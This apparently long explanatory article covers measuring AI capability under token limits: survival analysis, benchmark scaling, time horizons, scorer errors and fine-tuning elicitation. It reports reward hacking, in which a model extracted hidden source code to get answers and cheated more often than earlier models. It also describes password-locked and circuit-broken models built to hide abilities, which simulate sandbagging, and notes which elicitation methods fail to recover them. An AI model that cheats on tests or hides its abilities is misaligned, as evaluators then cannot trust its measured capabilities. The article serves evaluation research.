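Survival analysis becomes useful when runs have different limits, as when an evaluator starts with a low token limit and later adds runs with a higher one. Suppose five runs have a limit of 10M tokens and five have a limit of 40M. In the first group, two runs succeed, at 6M and 9M, and the other three are cut off. In the second group, four runs succeed, at 8M, 15M, 20M and 30M, and one is cut off. Counting every cut-off run as a failure gives a success rate of 60%, which is too low as an estimate for 40M because three of those runs were stopped at 10M. Leaving out the cut-off runs gives 100%, which is too high.

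The Kaplan–Meier method goes through the successes in order and compares each one with the number of runs still going.

| Tokens at success | Runs still going just before | Share without success afterwards | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6M | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10% |
| 8M | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 | 20% |
| 9M | 8 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 | 30% |
| 15M | 4 | 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525 | 47.5% |
| 20M | 3 | 0.525 × 2/3 = 0.35 | 65% |
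| 30M | 2 | 0.35 × 1/2 = 0.175 | 82.5% |

The three runs that ended at 10M count as still in progress until then and drop out of the calculation afterward. The estimate for 40M is 82.5%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points because there are so few runs.

The method assumes that the three cut-off runs would have done as well as the four others that reached 10M without success. That is reasonable if the evaluator set the limits in advance and assigned them at random, but wrong if the evaluator stopped the three runs because they looked stuck. If those runs could never have succeeded, the true rate is 60%, and the method overestimates it by more than 20 percentage points. The assumption can also fail if the model has information about its budget and rushes when the budget is small. None of the ten runs had more than 40M, so any estimate of the success rate at 100M from these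 runs must assume a shape for the curve.

By logging when each success came, an evaluator can also learn more about the flat part of a curve. In the constructed data, 100 of the 120 runs had a budget of at least 1M tokens. If the log showed that none of them had succeeded within its first 1M, the evaluator would have 100 failures at that budget instead of 20. The 95% upper bound on the success rate would fall from 13.9% to 3.0% without any extra runs, provided the model starts a long run the same way as a short one.

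### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

A run that submits a wrong answer and stops is not censored, because more tokens cannot change its result. If the three runs in the example had ended at 10M tokens with wrong answers, the success rate within 40M would be 60%. An evaluator who treated them as cut off would again estimate 82.5%.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, handle this by treating correct and incorrect completion as competing events. Let *h*₁(*t*) be the rate at which unfinished responses finish correctly at *t* tokens, and *h*₂(*t*) the rate at which they finish incorrectly. The share still unfinished is then

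*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*₁(*u*) + *h*₂(*u*)] d*u*)

and the share that has finished correctly is

*F*₁(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) *h*₁(*u*) d*u*

In the likelihood, a correct response contributes *h*₁*S* at the point where it finished, an incorrect one contributes *h*₂*S*, and one that reached the limit contributes only *S*. Unfinished responses therefore lower the estimated rates of both kinds of completion up to the limit, but they don't count as wrong answers.

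Ten model configurations each answered 2,787 problems from the MATH benchmark ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. One problem asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one response and the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit. An ordinary pass rate would count the wrong answer and the unfinished response as the same kind of failure.

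For every configuration, the rate of correct completion among unfinished responses rose early and then fell. Easier problems finish first, so the unfinished responses are increasingly those on hard problems, and the rate can fall even if individual responses don't become less promising as they get longer. Jiang and colleagues also found that weaker configurations mostly failed by giving wrong answers, whereas most of the stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. The best configuration, Gemma4-31B, was an exception because its responses were short and rarely reached the limit. Raising the limit would therefore probably help most of the stronger configurations more than the weaker ones, and comparing models at 4,096 tokens may understate the differences between them.

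The same methods suit agents with a limit on steps instead of tokens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates Kaplan–Meier curves for agents limited to 20 steps and uses logistic regression to model the chance that an agent stops at each step.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores respond to tokens on a wide range of tests. Their main experiment used three successive Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

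- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks done from a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, with 12 problems in expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 specialist academic questions
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations that a judge scores against doctors' criteria

Adding existing AISI data on 71 cybersecurity exercises and The Last Ones brought the total to 12 models, but no benchmark had results for all of them.

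Each model made five runs per task in each of two feedback conditions (the cyber data had only one). In each run, it could submit an answer, then revise it or try something else, up to 999 times. In one condition, the model was told only that each answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, what the answer scored, and the run ended at the first fully correct submission. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model. A run also ended if another model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

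From these runs the researchers drew a cumulative curve:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the best score in run *i*, κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, and **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*) is 1 if that happened within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs gives the whole curve, so the evaluator doesn't need separate runs at each budget. But the points are not independent, since an early success raises every later point. The curve also cannot fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

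The next table compares each benchmark's score at the top of its usual budget range with its score at the study's limit. The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are estimates, because their published limits are in hours and turns. The last column gives the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
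|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |

The study raised TerminalBench's budget by a factor of only 1.4, so the small raw gain is weak evidence of a plateau. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. The gains reported for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are averages, and they differed widely between models.

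To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end of its range, McFadyen and colleagues used

g_cap = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score in percentage points and the cap is the token limit. This is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, expressed as a rate per tenfold increase. They called growth weak if it was below 1 point. By this measure, the curve fitted to the constructed data is still growing at 100M tokens, at nearly 4 points per tenfold increase, although it will never rise above 80%.

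The 1-point line corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so a few runs can determine the result. Each model made 500 runs on SWE-Bench Pro in each feedback condition, and two late successes were enough to put it above the line. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs, and one late success was enough. A "still growing" result for one model on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence, but the broad pattern is more convincing. All six models were still improving at the limit on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the cybersecurity exercises. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

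### A flat curve with few runs left in it

HealthBench's curve stays flat over a 600-fold increase in tokens, but almost none of the runs used the full budget. All the runs without feedback and 99.5% of those with feedback ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The remaining 0.5% of runs with feedback ran out of tokens. Much of the right-hand part of the curve probably just carries forward the scores of runs that had already stopped, so the flat stretch is weaker evidence that more tokens don't help than its length suggests.

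The rule that ended these runs depended on how they were going, and Kaplan–Meier estimates fail in that situation. Stopping the runs made no difference if the models would have repeated themselves indefinitely, but if some would eventually have tried a new approach, the plateau is partly a result of the rule. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models' medical knowledge, the judge or the software around the models could each be responsible for the plateau. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34.5% of runs without feedback ended because they ran out of tokens, so many of its failures are censored.

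HealthBench scores also improved with repeated submissions. The share of runs scoring above the benchmark's median rose by about 14 points between the first submission and the best one, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions. The cumulative curve counts a run's best score as soon as the model reaches it, so most of this improvement must have come within about 16,000 tokens. An evaluator who allowed one submission and raised only the token budget would have missed it.

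Some of the 14 points may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers compared its HealthBench scores with those of two stronger models, using answers on which the stronger models roughly agreed. GPT-4o-mini's errors averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average score but not of the best score in a run. Suppose an answer deserves 0.30 and the pass mark is 0.38, the median pass mark in this study. With errors of that size, one submission would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of three equally good submissions would pass 75% of the time if the errors were independent. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the judge's errors clustered on particular questions.

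Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the effect on eventual success was not statistically significant. As with retries, this feedback is realistic only where success is easy to recognise.

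Splitting the token budget among several runs can also raise a score that has levelled off. On HealthBench, splitting 10M tokens among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded raised the average result from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting 5M tokens the same way raised the average from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added only about 3 points, and separate runs did not overtake a single long run until the total budget was close to the limit. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run.

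### Reach, reliability and efficiency

An average success rate of 80% can mean that a model always solves four tasks in five or that it solves every task four times in five. McFadyen and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of improvement between older and newer models. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

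Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a model could reach a task of average difficulty rose by about 49 percentage points on the cybersecurity exercises and by 63 on FrontierMath. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

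Efficiency improved most on the cybersecurity exercises, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many. These figures come only from successful runs, so they leave out the runs that the limit cut off, which used the most tokens. If older models had more of those runs, the true gain is larger.

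A test at one small budget may detect that a newer model is more efficient, because better efficiency moves the curve to the left. It could miss greater reach, which may appear only at large budgets, where the newer model solves tasks that the older one cannot. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, since a fixed small budget may increasingly understate progress.

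### Token limits and long tasks

Long tasks are the most likely to exceed a token limit. AISI found that about 8% of tasks in its private cybersecurity exercises were solved only when it raised the limit from 10M tokens to 50M. The average success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled, as one would expect if the tasks vary widely in how many tokens they need.

Each further percentage point of success therefore takes more tokens than the last. AISI and Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests, suggest tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first and then rises as more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. In the constructed data, it is at most 60M tokens per success at a budget of 3M, 25M at 10M, 40M at 30M and 125M at 100M. It is lowest at 10M, where the success rate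 is only half of what the model eventually reaches, so that budget is too small for measuring the top of the curve.

AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete a task with the time a skilled person would need, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The token count grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, though individual tasks varied a lot around the trend. An exponent of 1 means that a 40-hour task needs 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

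AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply a much steeper relationship, so they are only a loose guide. The plot is also censored, because it leaves out tasks that no agent solved within the limit. Some of those may be long tasks with very high token requirements, and including them would make the trend steeper.

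A fixed token budget distorts estimates of a model's time horizon because it cuts off long tasks first. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5M tokens to 50M, its estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimate for one recent model rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The estimated trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Estimates of how quickly dangerous abilities are growing can therefore depend on a limit evaluators chose mainly to save money or keep results comparable.

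The 14-hour estimate may be close to a ceiling set by the tasks. According to AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Even with a 2.5M-token limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

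AISI wrote then that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. A curve needs some failures on long tasks to show where success declines. The later estimates come from a penalised fit, which discourages extreme parameter values and can therefore give a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails. But that estimate depends partly on the penalty. The rise from 2 hours to 14 is good evidence that results under the small budget understated ability, but much weaker evidence that the true horizon is 14 hours.

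### When a model outgrows the tasks

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates time horizons for software work by running each task six times and fitting a logistic curve to success against human working time. It usually reports the point where the curve crosses 50%. Human time measures difficulty here, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, however long the agent works. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

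In May 2026, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model succeeds on 90% of four-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 38 hours. If it succeeds on 75% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve crosses 50% at 64 hours. With 20 tasks of that length, one more success would raise the rate from 70% to 75%, so it could add about 26 hours to the estimate.

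Errors in the human times add uncertainty. METR (2026) expects them to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One estimate is that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Censoring also affects the human times. METR mostly averages the times of people who finished a task and leaves out those who failed, which is like leaving out cut-off runs. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all models alike has little effect on the trend.

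The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to five hours. This flat region can produce a sudden jump in time horizon, just as a pass mark can produce a sudden rise in a success rate.

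In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored and considered useless. Harder tasks can therefore remove a ceiling effect but introduce a floor effect.

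### Scorers that accept or reject the wrong work

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software.

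| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

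A run in which the model cheats resembles a censored run, because the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done about as well as in its honest runs on similar tasks, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If so, the true figure would lie between 11 and 71 hours, but METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. METR based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

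A scorer can also create a ceiling by rejecting correct work. McFadyen and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's marking on Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models, which agreed with each other on 99.9% of submissions. GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 right ones, or 12%. A model could get past random rejections by submitting again, but nearly all the disagreements concerned three of the 20 questions in the check. If the judge consistently rejects the correct answer to a question, extra effort can't raise the score on that question.

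Coding benchmarks have the same weakness when their hidden tests reject valid solutions. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have tests that no valid solution can pass. A model that wrote a valid solution to every task would score 90%. A model that improves from 85% to 88% has cut its failures on the sound tasks from five to two, a much larger improvement than the three-point rise suggests. A model that scores 93% must have passed at least three of the faulty tasks without a valid solution, perhaps because it had seen the expected answers or exploited the tests.

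## Fine-tuning curves: bringing out an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a particular task, so it changes the model itself, unlike allowing more tokens or attempts. If the score rises from zero to 80% after 1,000 training examples, the examples may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The score before training cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it is zero in both cases.

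Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it affects who could reproduce the result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

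Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, propose as a working definition that a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. This distinction is harder to apply to fine-tuning because a training set can both bring out an ability and teach it. A hundred worked translations would show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, and also teach it some French.

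### Curves over trained parameters

One way to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it is to limit how much the training can change. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an evaluator can freeze nearly all of them. If only a hundred 16-bit parameters are left to train, they can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. If training them makes the model good at mathematics, most of the mathematical ability must have been there already.

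*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measures the share of the performance gap that such limited training recovers:

(score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

If a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, limited training that raises its score to 50% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, and the pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

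These figures suggest that latent ability can emerge gradually. If recovery follows the pharmacologists' curve, with 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, the slope is about 0.64 and only about a third of the rise falls within any tenfold range, which is too gradual to count as "sudden" here. A task that reached 50% at 1,000 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would have a slope of 1.3, and over 60% of its rise could fall within a tenfold range. The steepness of a parameter curve is therefore weak evidence of whether the ability was latent, and the number of parameters needed is better evidence.

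That number depends heavily on the training method. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate written solutions, while in reinforcement learning it wrote its own and was rewarded for correct answers.

| Trained parameters | Score with reinforcement learning | Score with supervised training |
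|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training gains less because it has to store the many incidental details of a written solution along with the method, since nothing marks them as irrelevant. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded. An evaluator who tried only supervised training would have seen a gain of 8 points at 120 parameters instead of 19.

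The starting score is less certain than it looks in the table. For another set of experiments, the paper uses untrained scores from earlier work, in which the same model scored 88.2% on the same problems. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points. The 12-point difference between the two untrained scores probably comes from prompting or scoring, so some of the gain from 76% may come from the model learning how to present an answer. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3% without training to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with full fine-tuning, although the 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the earlier work.

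*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, also from NeurIPS 2025, instead tried to bring out reasoning with very few examples. Fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out text. The paper suggests this is because reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger model.

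That may be right, but Morris and colleagues improved the 7-billion-parameter version by changing 13 parameters. They trained it with rewards on thousands of problems, whereas the other experiment used a handful of solutions to imitate. A flat fine-tuning curve may therefore mean that the evaluator chose the wrong kind of training.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose a more direct measure, excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

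The calculation starts with the number of bits needed to record a label, which is the correct answer to a training example. If the model assigns that answer a probability of *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits. Less probable answers therefore take more bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4.

The evaluator then presents the examples one at a time, recording the cost of each label before the model trains on it. The total is

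MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the *i*th question, yᵢ is its label, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the previous examples, and ℓ is the cost in bits. MDL stands for minimum description length. One can picture a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the questions. They start with identical copies of the model, and after each label they train their copies in the same way. MDL is the length of everything the sender has to transmit.

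Finally, the evaluator finishes the training, going through the examples again if that helps, and measures the average cost per label on new examples. With *n* training examples and a final model θ*, the definition is

EDL = MDL − *n* × L_test(θ*)

The subtraction removes the part of the labels that even the final model cannot predict. Without it, noisy data would make the model appear to have learned a lot. *Requential Coding* (2026) criticises codes of this type because they record the exact data, no matter how little the model learns from that data.

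Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that two models assign to the correct answer from 1/16 to 1/2. Each model's loss per label then falls from 4 bits to 1 bit. The first model has a latent ability, and its loss falls to 1 bit after a single example. The second has to learn the task, and its loss is still 4 bits after one example, then 3 after two, 2 after three, and 1 after four or more.

With four examples, encoding the labels takes 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 bits with the first model. Encoding four new labels with that model after training would take 4 bits, so its EDL is 3 bits. With the second model, encoding the original labels takes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 bits, and its EDL is 9 bits.

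| Training examples | EDL, latent ability | Per example | EDL, new ability | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 3.0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1.5 | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 bits | 0.75 | 9 bits | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.38 | 9 bits | 1.13 |

These models have matching scores before training and after four examples, but their EDL differs because the second model had to absorb three times as much information to reach the same score.

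The table also includes the two signatures that Donoway and colleagues propose. When training brings out an ability, EDL per example keeps falling as the training set grows, because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. When training teaches an ability, EDL per example rises over some range of training set sizes, because each example helps more once the model can combine it with others.

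A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, but a surprising label can carry more, so one example can have a large effect. If a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question, a "yes" carries three bits and rules out the other seven. Donoway and colleagues think elicitation works in much this way. A model might already be able to answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply fits the task.

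Small training sets make the measurement noisy. If the code length of each label has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the total for ten examples has a standard deviation of about 3 bits, which is as large as the first model's whole EDL. Evaluators would need to repeat the procedure with different examples and at several training-set sizes before trusting the shape of the curve.

### How teaching can produce a sudden rise

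Donoway and colleagues illustrate the rising stretch with the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. Suppose a task draws on *K* concepts, each training example shows one concept at random, and the model knows a concept once it has seen it. If knowing a concept makes its labels cheaper by Δ bits, the expected EDL per example is approximately

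(*K*Δ/*n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)]

For small *n* this is close to *n*Δ/2*K*, so it rises in proportion to the number of examples. It peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, when the model has seen 83% of the concepts, and then falls as more examples repeat concepts the model has already seen. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at 179 examples, but it takes 519 examples on average to see every concept.

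The effect on an elicitation curve depends on how many of the 100 concepts each question requires. If each question requires only one, the model can answer 63% of the questions after 100 examples and 95% after 300. If the task requires all 100 concepts at once, the chance of success is under 1% after 300 examples, about 50% after 500 and over 90% after 700. The second curve stays flat and then rises suddenly, as it would for any task whose steps must all succeed, so a sudden rise over training examples is not evidence that the ability was latent.

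Real networks may also learn a single skill abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. Some abilities appeared suddenly when the model learned certain patterns for drawing on earlier parts of a text, and the timing varied with the random start. This happened during original training, not fine-tuning, but it is another way new ability can produce a jump.

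### When format looks like ability

Most tests require answers in a certain form as well as the right content, and models tend to learn the form much faster. Suppose every label reads "The answer is" followed by one of four letters. At first, the model's loss is 20 bits on the opening phrase and 2 bits on the letter. After one example, the loss on the phrase falls to zero, but the model still guesses the letter at random. EDL is 20 bits per example with one example, 2 with ten and 0.2 with 100, which is exactly the pattern expected from elicitation, even though the model can't answer any of the questions.

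The score can mislead in the same way if the scorer rejects answers in the wrong format. After one example, a model that only guesses would climb from zero to 25% by guessing in the right format, and a model that already knew 80% of the answers would climb from zero to at least 80%. An early jump therefore shows that something was easy to bring out, but the evaluator has to find out whether it was knowledge or the right answer format.

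Learning the format can also hide the fact that fine-tuning is teaching the model the task. EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and then rise as it begins to learn the task, so an evaluator who stopped early would see only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the label that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand. In the example, counting only the letter correctly gives an EDL of zero.

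### Tests of the signatures

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tested EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning in several model families. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the signatures to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

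Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention of this kind in their preview of a companion study. They taught models multiplication before measuring EDL on a task that required it. The signature changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers put the ability there themselves. When they shuffled the labels as a control, EDL fell to nearly zero, which confirmed that it was not just measuring the amount of training.

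The same preview gives rough limits on how much information a trained parameter can absorb before performance suffers: about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. Suppose one task requires 500 bits at 0.05 bits per parameter, and another requires 50,000 bits at 1 bit per parameter. The first needs 10,000 trained parameters and the second 50,000. The second task requires 100 times as much information but only five times as many parameters, so parameter counts may separate elicitation from teaching less clearly than EDL does.

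The main weakness of EDL is that two training procedures can give different values for the same model and data, as Donoway and colleagues prove. If an evaluator trained the model with the latent ability so cautiously that each example changed it only slightly, its losses on successive examples might also be 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. It would then have the same EDL as the model that had to learn the ability. The researchers advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. But a procedure that suits one model may suit another badly, so an evaluator should try several before concluding that an ability is new.

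The theory also covers only supervised training, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement learning that Morris and colleagues used to get their best results with 13 parameters. Computing EDL requires correct labels, which may not exist for a dangerous task that no expert has completed.

### Models with a known hidden ability

When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the evaluator usually cannot tell whether the model had it. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

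They did this for four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from a broad test called MMLU. The models had about 7 billion parameters and in most cases imitated a model with 1 billion.

On the three tasks with longer answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The abilities were known to be latent in both cases, so needing hundreds of examples does not prove that training taught the skill. One likely reason MMLU needed more is that a multiple-choice label contains so little information. Three hundred letters, each from four equally likely options, carry 600 bits, and a single page of working can carry more.

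When the researchers locked a model on both code and mathematics, training on one also improved the other, and on some tasks this worked even if each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked helped much less. Oddly, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, so even poor examples can recover some of a locked ability.

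Poor demonstrations still limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered. When fine-tuned on solutions from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many solutions they were trained on. An evaluator who did not know about the password might have mistaken this plateau for the limit of the models' ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from evaluations that fine-tune a new model on an older model's outputs, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3.

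The researchers also tried several forms of reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise good answers but has no demonstrations. In one, the model generated 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that there were hardly ever correct solutions to learn from. When the locked model wrote random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

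This is a floor within the training process. Fifty cycles of 640 solutions make 32,000 attempts. If the locked model solved a problem once in a million attempts, there would be a 97% chance that all 32,000 would fail, leaving training with nothing to reward. The curve would stay flat until the first few successes, and then might rise quickly. In these experiments, adding medium-quality demonstrations often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

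### The Elicitation Game

A password lock might be unusually easy to undo. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a tougher version using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. To compare the two kinds of lock, they tried to recover the hidden ability from models with each one, using prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

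On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who used only prompts would therefore have found the circuit-broken models' hidden ability on multiple-choice questions but missed it on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining techniques helped, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

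### Sandbagging as a floor made by the model

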